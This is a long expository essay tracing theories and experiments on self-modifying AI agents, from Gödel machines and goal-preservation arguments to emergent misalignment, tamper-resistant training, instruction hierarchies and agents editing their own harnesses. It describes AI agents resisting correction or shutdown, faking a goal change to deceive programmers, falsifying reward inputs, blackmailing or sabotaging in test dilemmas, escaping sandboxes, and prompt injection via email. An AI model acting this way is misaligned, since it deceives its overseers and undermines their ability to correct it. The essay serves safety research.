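Secure boot establishes which software a computer loaded, but not how that software behaves afterwards. A signed kernel can contain a flaw that lets an attacker alter it in memory while it runs. Restarting the computer reloads the signed version, which still contains the flaw. Software can also change its behaviour without any change to its code if it reads unsigned data, as GRUB did with its settings.

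This matters especially for a system that is meant to modify itself. Suppose an AI agent's program is signed, and each time it starts it reads notes that it wrote earlier. The program passes the same check every time, but the notes may lead it to act quite differently than before. Someone could sign the notes too, though the signature would mean little unless they had read and understood every revision. Similarly, engineers can use a hash to confirm that a model's weights are unchanged, but they cannot tell from a matching hash how the model will behave.

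## 2001 to 2026: theories of agents that could change their own goals

Privilege rings, verified kernels and secure boot are all meant to protect a core from changes. Some theorists have instead considered an agent that could rewrite anything about itself, and asked whether it would choose to change its goals. If it had its own reasons to keep them, nobody would need to lock them. In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, described such an agent, a "seed AI" that would improve its own ability to make improvements.

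These theories usually represent an agent's goals as a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed an agent that can rewrite any part of its software, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

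The machine starts with a problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, its environment and its utility function, which is typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof of this statement:

utility of switching to the new program now > utility of keeping the present program

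Keeping the present program includes continuing to search for better rewrites, so a proof that a rewrite is better than keeping the program also shows that it is better than waiting for any other rewrite the searcher would find later. Schmidhuber's theorem to this effect assumes that the axioms are consistent. The axioms would also have to be true for the rewrite to work as well in practice as the proof implies.

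The new program can replace everything except a few items that the hardware reserves, such as the clock and the incoming data. Even the proof searcher can be replaced: if the best way to earn reward were to repeat one simple action forever, the machine might delete the searcher to save time. The machine may also change its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. Its rule for accepting changes protects its goals, and changes to the rule must also satisfy it. EURISKO, by contrast, changed its rules first and checked afterwards whether the changes helped.

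The machine has to ignore any improvement that it cannot prove worthwhile. Some proofs should be easy, such as showing that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment the change takes. Others may be impossible, because Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, 2026) reports that self-improving agents are moving from research prototypes to deployed systems. But *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that practical systems have replaced proof with statistical tests.

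### Proving that a successor is safe

Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved from a set of axioms, T, that the action is safe. It is considering replacing itself with a faster version that follows the same rule. The faster version will find proofs that the original has not seen, so the original cannot check them one by one. It needs instead the general principle that whatever T proves safe is safe.

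The obstacle is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement S, if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T also proves S. T therefore cannot prove that its own proof of S would be reliable unless it can also prove S. *Tiling Agents*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, calls this limitation the Löbian obstacle. An agent "tiles" if it can produce successors like itself in a repeating pattern. The original agent could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but each generation could then prove less than the one before.

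Milawa, the proof checker that replaces itself, avoids the obstacle because its users decide whether the formulas its original rules can prove are true. An agent that wants its successor's actions to be safe has to make that judgment itself.

Schmidhuber argues that a proof in favour of one rewrite also covers every later rewrite it leads to, so the machine does not need a separate proof for each level. The statement it has to prove does cover those later rewrites, but this does not show that the machine could find a proof when the argument depends on its successor's future proofs being true.

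The obstacle applies to agents that require logical certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch results for agents that reason with probabilities. They assume the world is "fair", meaning that an agent's results depend only on its outward behaviour, not on how it thinks. Any plan that involves self-modification then has an equivalent that produces the same behaviour without it. The two plans have equal expected utility, so the agent never has a positive reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues call the simplest version of this result unsatisfying because the agent chooses its whole plan in a single calculation. A real agent would have to trust later decisions it could not yet work out.

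### Omohundro's argument

In 2008 the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that most sufficiently intelligent agents would try to preserve their goals, whatever those goals were. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, explain the argument with an agent that makes paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. It can compare the two futures only by the number of paperclips in each. A future in which it wants thumbtacks will probably contain fewer paperclips, so it keeps its present goal.

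Omohundro allowed for exceptions. An agent might care about the form of its utility function for its own sake, or might need to free the memory that stores it. It might also gain by showing other agents that its goals had changed. For example, an agent that visibly valued revenge might deter attackers.

The argument assumes that the agent judges a change of goal by its current goal. But when the mail program changed a minus sign to a plus in its scoring routine, it used the altered routine to decide whether the total had gone up.

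### Three ways to value a change of goal

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model. At each step, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the utility function its next version will use. It can keep its current goals by choosing the same function again.

They compared three kinds of agent:

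- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with whatever utility function it will have at that time.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present function, but assumes that it will go on choosing actions as it does now.
- A realistic agent also uses its present function, but predicts how a change would affect its later actions.

One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with "return 1", which gives the maximum score to everything.

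Suppose the agent earns an average of 0.6 per step while it is trying to win. After the switch, every move scores the same, so it plays carelessly and averages 0.1 per step. Each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, so the weights add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

| Agent | Value of keeping its function | Value of switching | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 1 × 10 = 10 | Switches |
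| Ignorant | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.5 | Keeps its function |

The realistic agent's first step still earns 0.6 because its current version chooses that move. The remaining steps have a total weight of 9. If the agent somehow expected to play just as well after the switch, the two values would be equal and it might accept.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a hedonistic agent can always make an optimal choice by replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1. In the worst case, the agent would then care only about surviving to keep collecting its score, and could be hard to stop. An ignorant agent has no reason to make or avoid this change, so it could damage itself by accident.

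### When a realistic agent keeps its goals

Everitt and colleagues also proved that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes, even if it can make any change at any time. A policy is a rule for choosing an action from the history so far. Let π₁ be the agent's first policy, let πₜ be its policy at step t, and let Q₁(h, a) be the realistic value of action a after history h, according to the first utility function. For every history h that the agent actually produces:

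Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

Each later version therefore does as well by the original standard as the first version would have. The proof goes one step at a time. Choosing a new policy that would act worse in some situation that might arise would lower the expected total, so a version that acts optimally would not choose it. The first version acts optimally by assumption.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) had earlier shown that, under some usual assumptions, agents would not choose to modify their utility functions. Everitt and colleagues point out that this result established only that some optimal policy makes no changes. An ignorant agent also has such a policy, but might still follow a different optimal policy and damage itself.

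The stronger theorem also has conditions:

- The first version must act optimally and know what each modification would do.
- The utility function must score events in the world, not the modifications themselves.
- Modifications must not affect what the agent expects to observe, except through the actions they lead to.
- The guarantee covers only situations that the agent actually reaches. A later policy could be bad in others.

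No existing agent acts optimally or knows the effects of every change to itself. The theorem describes an ideal agent and does not establish how far an agent could fall short of that ideal before it began to accept harmful changes.

### Goals that need correction

The reasoning that leads a realistic agent to reject "return 1" also gives it a reason to resist its designers. If they made a mistake in its utility function, the agent will expect a corrected version to do worse by the mistaken standard. For the same reason, an agent that is supposed to learn its goals gradually may try to stop learning. Everitt and colleagues add that it may also stop exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers the reward it expects. The lock on the mail program's scoring routine would also have protected any mistake in it, but the program itself would not have resisted a correction.

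In 2024, the American AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a compromise in which an agent would have metagoals, which are goals about how its other goals may change. Some metagoals aim to keep those goals stable, while others let them evolve at a controlled pace. He based the scheme on fixed-point theorems, which give conditions under which a repeated change settles into a stable state.

Suppose, for example, that the first revision moves the agent's goals by one unit, and each later revision moves them at most half as far as the one before. The total movement cannot exceed 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 units. Such a limit depends on a good measure of distance between goals. Changing a minus sign to a plus alters only one symbol, but it reversed what the mail program counted as a mistake. The metagoals would also be part of the agent, so they would last only if the agent kept valuing them or something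 else protected them.

### An agent with a reason to change

Miller and colleagues describe a case in which an agent does better by its present goals if it changes them. They call it a counterexample to the strong orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal in every environment. Three conditions make such a change likely:

1. The agent expects the change to produce a better result by its old utility function.
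2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Others can observe its utility function, at least in part.

In one story, programmers worry that a paperclip-making agent will become dangerous, and consider switching it off. The agent could promise to consider their welfare, but the programmers would realize it might break the promise once it no longer feared them. It therefore rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' wishes.

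Suppose the agent would make 1,000 paperclips if it kept its original goal and stayed on, but there is only a 20% chance that the programmers would leave it on with that goal. Its expected output is then 200 paperclips. With the shared goal, it is certain to stay on and will make 500. The change therefore scores higher under the original function, which counts only paperclips.

The agent may have reason to change its goal rather than just act as if it had, because the programmers respond to the function they can read as well as to the agent's behaviour. Faking the change might also work. If the programmers would switch off an agent they caught faking, and had a 30% chance of catching it, the agent could expect 700 paperclips from deception. With a 60% chance, it could expect only 400, so a real change would be better. Whether an agent keeps its goal may therefore depend on how good it is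 at deception.

This does not contradict the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, which assumes that the modification itself does not affect what happens to the agent. Here it does, which also breaks the fairness assumption of Demski and colleagues. A Gödel machine could accept the change if it could prove that the new function was better by the standard of the old one.

If everyone could see that an agent could not change its goal module, they would gain nothing by pressing the agent to change it, but they might press whoever maintained the module instead. Miller and colleagues do not think their examples make advanced AI less dangerous. The agent in their story ends up sharing the universe with rivals, and competition gradually pushes them all towards nearly the same utility function.

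### A fixed function with false inputs

In a 2014 paper on what he called utility function security, Roman Yampolskiy, one of Miller's co-authors, had surveyed ways to protect an agent's goals. One threat to those goals is wireheading, in which an agent gets a high score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. The name comes from experiments in which animals stimulated the reward centres of their own brains. Yampolskiy concluded that wireheading remained an unsolved problem for self-improving systems above a certain level of ability, although many researchers expected rational agents to avoid it.

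Everitt and colleagues say that their theorem does not rule out false inputs. Suppose the chess agent cannot change its utility function, which simply returns the latest reward, but can change the program that reports the results of games. If that program reports a win at every step, the reward is always 1 and the total is 10, compared with 6 for playing honestly. A realistic agent will falsify the results, because its current utility function scores false reports higher. A fixed cost module like the one the AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed in 2022 could face the same problem, since it would still depend on its inputs.

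Hibbard proposed calculating utility in two steps. The agent first uses everything it has observed to build a model of the world and then scores the state of the world in that model. In a good model, altering the report does not win any games, so the agent would gain nothing by doing it.

This moves some of the difficulty into the model. The designers cannot know in advance how the agent will represent a chess game, let alone a person's welfare, so Hibbard would give it a description to match against structures in the model it learns. If the description matches the wrong structure, the agent will pursue the wrong thing even though its utility function is intact.

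An agent that learns its values from people could also score well by changing those people. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) suggests using the values people hold at one time to judge outcomes at another. For example, the agent could evaluate the world of 2050 by the values people hold today, so persuading them to want less would not raise its score. But people sometimes change their minds for good reasons, and Hibbard also discusses how an AI could adapt as human values evolve.

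### A utility function that no longer steers

Researchers use the phrase "actual effectiveness" for whether a protected core still determines what the system does. Protecting an agent's utility function alone is not enough, because the agent multiplies the function's values by probabilities, much as the mail program multiplied scores by confidences.

Suppose an agent's goal module gives 10 points to an accurate financial report and 0 to an inaccurate one. The agent predicts a 95% chance that a report will be accurate if it checks the figures and a 40% chance if it guesses, so checking has an expected value of 9.5 points and guessing has an expected value of 4. Then the agent rewrites its predictor to run faster, and the new version wrongly gives guessing a 99% chance of success. Guessing now has an expected value of 9.9 points, so the agent stops checking, even though the goal module has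 not changed.

The part that selects actions can also make the module irrelevant. To save time, an agent might store its usual responses to familiar situations and consult the module only in new ones. As it gains experience, it will consult the module less and less. Other code might also send commands to the agent's tools without calculating utility.

The builder therefore needs guarantees about everything between the module and the agent's actions. The builder could fix the rule for choosing actions, for example by having the agent always take the highest-scoring one. The predictor is harder to restrict, because an agent that never changes its predictions cannot learn. The builder could test each new predictor on events whose outcomes are already known, and reject it if it did badly. This test would catch the mistake about guessing only if it included enough guessed reports.

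A realistic agent should reject a bad predictor for the same reason it rejects "return 1", but it has to make that decision with the predictor it already has. The model of Everitt and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that self-modification never changes the beliefs the agent uses to judge the future.

### Improvements that make learning harder

Even changes that pass a test can make predictions less reliable. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study an agent that can change the set of rules it is able to learn. They measure the set's flexibility by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples to which the rules can assign every combination of yes and no answers.

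One of their examples is an agent that separates yes from no with polynomial curves. Curves of degree d have a VC dimension of d + 1, so with degree 9 the agent can match any set of answers to 10 different examples, even answers chosen by tossing a coin. A perfect match therefore does not show how well the agent will predict the next answer. If the agent raises the degree whenever this improves the fit, each change will look like progress, but its predictions on new examples may get worse.

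Wang and colleagues proved that an agent can reliably learn from a limited number of examples, whatever process produces them, if and only if the VC dimension of all the rules it could reach by modifying itself has a finite limit. They call the conflict between immediate gains and this requirement the utility–learning tension.

One proposal requires each change to pass two gates. The new version must reduce the error on separate test data by a fixed margin, after an allowance for chance, and its rules must stay within a limit on flexibility that the designer sets beforehand. With high probability, every change that passes reduces the true error by at least the margin. If the true error starts at 30%, the lowest achievable error is 10% and the margin is two percentage points, the gates can accept at most ten changes.

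The result assumes that all the data come from one unchanging source, which is rarely true of an agent working in the world. The agent in the model also accepts any change it can prove gives an immediate gain, whereas a Gödel machine considers the effects over the rest of its life. The proof that an agent will destroy its ability to learn requires a utility function that rewards flexibility for its own sake. Without that reward, the agent could still destroy its ability to learn, but this is not inevitable.

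The gates work only if the agent cannot weaken them. Wang and colleagues suggest making them immutable, enforcing them from outside the agent, or requiring every change to a gate to keep the same limit. They do not claim to have solved the problem of how to protect the mechanism that protects the gates.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the argument to human oversight. Human feedback is also a small set of examples, so an agent that had lost the ability to learn from such sets might stop responding to correction, even if its stated goals had not changed and it was not trying to resist.

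### The claim that no internal rule is safe

Zhang and colleagues conclude more broadly that no safety rule written inside a fully self-modifying program is guaranteed to last. Their program contains a complete description of itself. It repeatedly simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, passes the result to an evaluator, and uses a modifier to write the next version. The evaluator and modifier are also part of the code.

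Their main theorem states that such a program can reach any possible source code through a finite series of changes. So for any given safety rule, some series would rewrite it. An evaluator that rejected those changes would not protect the rule permanently, because another series would rewrite the evaluator. Zhang and colleagues conclude that only a boundary outside the program can protect a rule unconditionally.

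The proof does not support the theorem as stated. A step is defined as the result of running the program's own stored evaluator and modifier on its own code, so each version has exactly one successor. But the proof replaces these stored parts, first with an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that works through all possible data, and finally with a modifier that outputs any desired code. It therefore shows what someone could reach by choosing those parts freely, which may be very different from what the program will do.

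A simple counterexample is a program whose modifier always returns the code unchanged. It fits their definition but can never reach any code except its own. A more useful program might have a modifier that can change everything except the safety rule and the modifier itself. The first step preserves both, so the second step uses the same modifier and preserves them again, and so on. The seL4 team used the same kind of reasoning to prove that their kernel's invariants always hold.

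Zhang and colleagues could reply that a program with such a modifier is not fully self-modifying. That definition would assume most of the conclusion, because a program that can write anything anywhere can overwrite its safety rules. Everitt and colleagues also allow every possible change, but they ask which changes an agent would choose. An agent might be able to erase a rule but never have a reason to do so.

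Zhang and colleagues also show that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether that program meets a given standard of performance. A gate therefore cannot judge every change correctly, but it can still reject every change it cannot verify. A Gödel machine does this, and so misses some improvements.

Their practical advice is stronger than their proof, because the argument for the restricted modifier works only if someone knows exactly what the modifier will do. In an agent built on a large language model, the model proposes the changes, and nobody can predict all of them. A software fault or an attacker might also write to memory without using the modifier. An outside boundary can block a write to the safety rule even if nobody predicted where it would come from.

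Such a boundary is a reference monitor for the program's goals. It cannot ensure that the protected rule is good or that the rest of the agent still follows it.

Zhang and colleagues call human and institutional oversight the only boundary of this kind at present, although in their result they also mention hardware and external software, which have both long existed. They want people to be able to veto self-modifications and audit the system regularly, with the controls kept physically and administratively out of the program's reach. The agent could not overwrite the people holding the veto, but they might have to rely on its explanation of what a change would do.

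## 2022 to 2026: where goals sit in a neural network

Theories of self-modifying agents usually give the agent a separate utility function to protect. An agent built on a neural network may have no such part. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an architecture that would include one.

### LeCun's cost module

In LeCun's design, a perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts what each action would lead to, and an actor searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the cost as a single number for the agent's "discomfort". The module that computes it has two parts:

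- The intrinsic cost measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or a violation of a built-in rule. It is hard-wired, and training cannot change it.
- The critic predicts the intrinsic cost the agent will face later. It learns from experience.

The agent's ultimate goal is to keep the intrinsic cost low over the long run. It can simulate only a short way ahead, so it needs the critic to estimate later costs. For example, a delivery robot could compare two routes by adding the intrinsic cost of each route's next ten steps to the critic's estimate for everything after them.

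| Route | Intrinsic cost, next ten steps | Critic's estimate of later cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across a wet floor | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| Around it | 6 | 10 | 16 |

The robot goes around. But most of each total was the critic's prediction. If the true later cost of going around is 30, the robot has chosen the worse route even though its intrinsic cost is intact. The critic can also learn to associate cost with the wrong thing. If the robot's falls usually happened near yellow warning signs, the critic may predict a high cost near anything yellow. The robot would then avoid yellow objects, so it would rarely have the experiences that could correct the mistake.

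LeCun's paper makes the intrinsic cost a weighted sum of several terms:

intrinsic cost = u₁ × term₁ + u₂ × term₂ + …

Another part of the agent, the configurator, sets the weights u₁, u₂ and so on, so the agent can focus on different things at different times. The terms are fixed, but the configurator has to learn how to use them. If it set the weight on "injury to people" close to zero, that term would hardly affect the total. The prepaid electricity meters had the same kind of weakness, because their tariff was unprotected.

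The intrinsic cost also depends on learned perception. Suppose the perception module produces a list of numbers, the third of which happens to rise as a person gets closer, and the builder writes a cost that penalizes high values of that number. After more training, the third number might track the brightness of the room and the eighth might track people, so the robot would avoid lamps instead of people. The builder could freeze the perception module too, but then the robot could no longer learn to recognize anything new.

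V-JEPA 2, a world model Meta released in 2025, is a practical example of this problem. It lets a robot arm plan by comparing the predicted result of each action with a picture of the desired result, and it scores the action by the distance between the two. The formula for that distance is fixed, but it is applied to learned descriptions of the pictures, so what counts as close depends on the training.

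Even with perfect perception, someone has to specify the right cost. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that the design could produce controllable, kind AI only if someone solves a hard technical problem centred on the intrinsic cost. A cost for a low battery is easy to write because a sensor can measure the charge, but no sensor measures kindness. A builder could train a network to recognize kindness and then freeze it, but the actor would search for the plan that scored best, which could be one the network wrongly classified as kind.

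LeCun still favours world models, and Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he left Meta to build them at his company, AMI, and considers large language models a dead end. He is also unworried by recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments. "Those agents are doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do," he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, and he blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes. His criticism of the sandboxes is reasonable, but an agent with a badly written intrinsic cost would also do exactly what its builders had asked.

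### Language models have no such part

In Seoul that October, LeCun said developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, according to the South Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. It changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge of grammar, chemistry and programming.

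No separate part of a language model's network specifies the model's purpose. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes the values the company intends its Claude models to have, and it plays a central role in their training. Training only pushes the network's weights towards the document, rather than installing it as a goal module. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution’s ideals", so locking the document would not stop the behaviour from drifting.

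A toy example shows why behaviours that share weights are hard to separate. Suppose one weight, w, affects both how carefully a model writes code and how honestly it answers questions. The care score is 2w and the honesty score is 3w. At first w is 1, so the scores are 2 and 3. A developer then trains the model on careless code until the care score is −2. That makes w −1, so the honesty score falls to −3, even though the training included no questions. A real network has billions of weights and could learn to write careless code without changing its other behaviour, but only experiments can show whether it does.

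Researchers disagree about how tangled real networks are. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most neurons, the small units that make up a network, have an understandable job, and that earlier evidence of arbitrary mixtures came from weak tools and older designs. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, reports Cammarata's finding that about 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B seemed to have one main job and only 2% to 4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, engineers will find it much easier to see what a network is doing. But a neuron that recognizes deception could help a model detect lies or tell them, so locking that neuron would not preserve the model's attitude to lying.

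Some dispositions are concentrated. In 2024, researchers found that the refusal of harmful requests in 13 open chat models depended largely on a single pattern of internal activity. Suppressing the pattern removed most refusals and left the models' other abilities nearly intact. Engineers can monitor a disposition more easily if they can locate it, but this also makes the disposition easier to remove.

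### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. In some answers, it praised the idea of AI ruling over humans. The original model never gave such answers to these questions. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

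A second experiment used the same flawed code, but the user now asked for the flaws, to use in a computer security class. The model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. The code alone therefore cannot explain the effect, and the model in the first experiment seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would hide flaws from a user. In another version, the training examples contained flawed code only when the request included a certain phrase. That model gave bad answers only when the phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase could easily have judged the model safe.

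In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) examined the insides of models before and after such training. The internal changes on the training examples and on the unrelated questions had moderate or high overlap, much as the toy model's shared weight would suggest. The researchers could also use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict how aligned it would be on particular questions. They tried different training schedules to find one that taught the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere, but found no strong example.

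Reversing the damage takes just as little training. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to realign a misaligned model. This helps a developer who notices the problem, but it also means that a small amount of training can shift these dispositions in either direction.

### How far alignment training spreads

If bad behaviour spreads from narrow training, good behaviour might too. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Claude Why*, giving older Claude models fictional dilemmas in which the model could pursue its goal or avoid shutdown by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it took the unethical option.

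| Training examples | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with the AI explaining its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set with explanations | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

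The second row is surprising because thousands of examples of correct behaviour in nearly the same situation made little difference. Explanations helped much more. The advice in the last row worked as well as the largest set with a small fraction of the text, even though none of it involved an AI facing a dilemma of its own. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the rate rose to 19%.

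The advice also improved results on a separate, broader audit of the model's behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out audits, so it mainly made the problem harder to detect. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later training.

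Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that their safety training attached good behaviour to a character called Claude, and that when the model played another character, it fell back on what it had learned from other stories about AI. If so, changing a few words of text can weaken a disposition without changing the weights.

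Kutasov and colleagues caution that a score of zero on their tests does not guarantee the same result in other situations, and that these methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewarded cheating. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, is less optimistic, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Developers cannot yet predict when narrow training will change a model almost everywhere, or when training with broad aims will change it almost nowhere.

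Checking the result is becoming harder too. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people may learn less by reading what a model writes. The team now puts more effort into inspecting models' internal activity.

### Safeguards that resist further training

Anyone who can fine-tune a model can try to undo its safety training. In 2023, researchers showed that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples could remove many of its safeguards. Other researchers have since tried to build models whose safeguards survive such attempts.

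In TAR, a method from 2024, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the same fine-tuning would achieve less. TAR withstood attacks of up to 5,000 training steps in its creators' tests. Another group soon found that modest changes to the attack, some as small as a different random order for the data, could defeat it. A defense that passes its developers' tests may still fail in use, because an attacker can try many variations and keep the one that works.

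A second approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In 2025, researchers removed texts about biological hazards before training a model, which then resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such texts. The model could still use hazardous information in its prompt. A later study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* covers a related idea, confining knowledge with both good and harmful uses to modules that an operator can switch on or off, though the switch itself then needs protection.

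These methods have worked best for knowledge, because a model that never learned something has to be taught it from scratch. Filtering cannot supply a goal. A model also needs a lot of general ability to pursue any goal, and that ability makes the model easier to teach a different one. If tamper-resistant training did work for goals, it would hinder the developer's corrections as well as an attacker's changes.

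### What locking the weights would establish

A builder could more simply forbid all further training. A hash would show whether the weights file had changed, and measured boot could show that a computer had loaded that file. Users of a model on someone else's computer need more evidence, because the provider might be running a different model.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* described FlashProve, a prototype for proving which model produced a response. The provider first commits to a specific set of weights, then sends each response with a cryptographic proof that those weights produced it. Users could then detect whether a routing service had substituted a cheaper model or an attacker had altered the response in transit.

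The proofs take far more computing than the response itself. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times, so a response that took 10 seconds of computing would need about 12 to 16 minutes on the same hardware. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes checks that need less computing, for services that already hide users' prompts from the provider. The strength of the guarantee depends on the method. Proofs can also keep a provider's weights secret. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies proofs of this kind to a version of DeepSeek, a large Chinese model.

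Such a proof covers one calculation, from a given input and weights to an output. For a language model, the input includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any notes from earlier sessions and the results of tools. Suppose a shopping agent has a note reading "ask before spending more than $50", and someone changes the figure to $5,000. The agent may then buy a $900 laptop without asking. Every proof will still be valid, because the right model processed the note it was given. Changing the tools can have as large an effect. If an agent is given access to email, a request to "send the report" that previously did nothing may reach a thousand customers. The weights also remain exposed to bit flips unless the hardware prevents them.

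### Privilege levels learned from examples

Because the input matters so much, model developers have tried to make models prioritize some parts of it. OpenAI's ranking puts the company's own system-level rules first, then the application developer's instructions, then the user's requests. Text from web pages and tools has no authority, even if written as a command.

This resembles privilege rings, except that no processor enforces it. A language model receives all the text as one sequence, with markers that show where each part came from, and every part can influence every later token. The model has to learn from examples what the markers mean, whereas in von Neumann's 1945 design the hardware acted on the marks that separated instructions from data.

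OpenAI researchers described this kind of training in 2024. In one of their examples, an assistant reads an email containing an order to forward the user's whole inbox. The correct response is to treat the order as part of the email and ignore it. After training on many such conflicts, GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted more attacks, including some kinds left out of the training.

Later tests show that the method is still weak but improving. IHEval, a 2025 set of 3,538 test cases, includes conflicts between instructions of different rank, and the best open model tested resolved only 48% of these conflicts correctly. Another study that year found that several leading models followed the system's instruction less than half the time when the user asked for a different format, such as another language or length. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that training on a new set of conflicts had raised a small GPT-5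 model's average score across 16 tests from about 84% to about 94%.

An agent that faced 50 conflicts a day and handled 94% of them correctly would get about three wrong, and an attacker would look for wording that produced those errors. A faulty ring check can also let an attacker in, but engineers can find the fault and repair it. A trained model's errors can't be traced to a single line of code, and more training may introduce others.

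Ranking instructions also determines only which one comes first. If a developer's top-level instruction is to protect the customer's interests, the model still has to infer what those interests are in each case, using the same weights that produce the rest of its output.

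## 2023 to 2026: AI agents that edit their own code and settings

An agent's behaviour depends on both its model and its harness, the ordinary code that gives the model tools, memory, instructions and permissions. Because the harness is a set of files, an agent that can write software can also edit its own harness. Since 2023, researchers have built agents that improve themselves mainly by editing their harnesses, while the model's weights stay the same.

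### Four layers an agent can change

Zhang and colleagues, who argued that no rule inside a fully self-modifying program is guaranteed to last, sort self-modification into four layers. A coding agent that kept forgetting to run a project's tests could try to fix the problem in any of the four layers.

| Layer | Possible change | What the change affects |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and context | Add "run the tests before finishing" to the prompt | Any session that uses the prompt |
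| Memory and skills | Save a note about the tests, or a script that runs them | Later sessions that load the note or script |
| Harness code | Refuse to mark a task as finished until the tests pass | Every task run with that harness |
| Weights | Fine-tune the model on examples in which it runs the tests | Everything that uses the model, often in unexpected ways |

A prompt or note is text that the model reads and may not follow. A rule in the harness code applies no matter what the model writes, but only until a person or program edits that code.

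Most self-improving agents do not change their own weights, partly because training a model takes so much computing. Some researchers have begun to explore systems that do. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes experiments in which a model edits its own weights and repairs a damaged copy of itself. *HELIX* (2026) proposes a cycle in which the model and the harness change together.

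### STOP, an improver that improved itself

An early example of an agent rewriting its harness came from Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. They wrote a short program called an improver. Given another program and a way to score it, the improver asked the language model GPT-4 for several better versions, scored them and returned the best. They then told the improver to improve its own code. To score a new improver, I, they measured how good the programs it produced were:

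score of I = average, over a set of tasks, of u(I(s))

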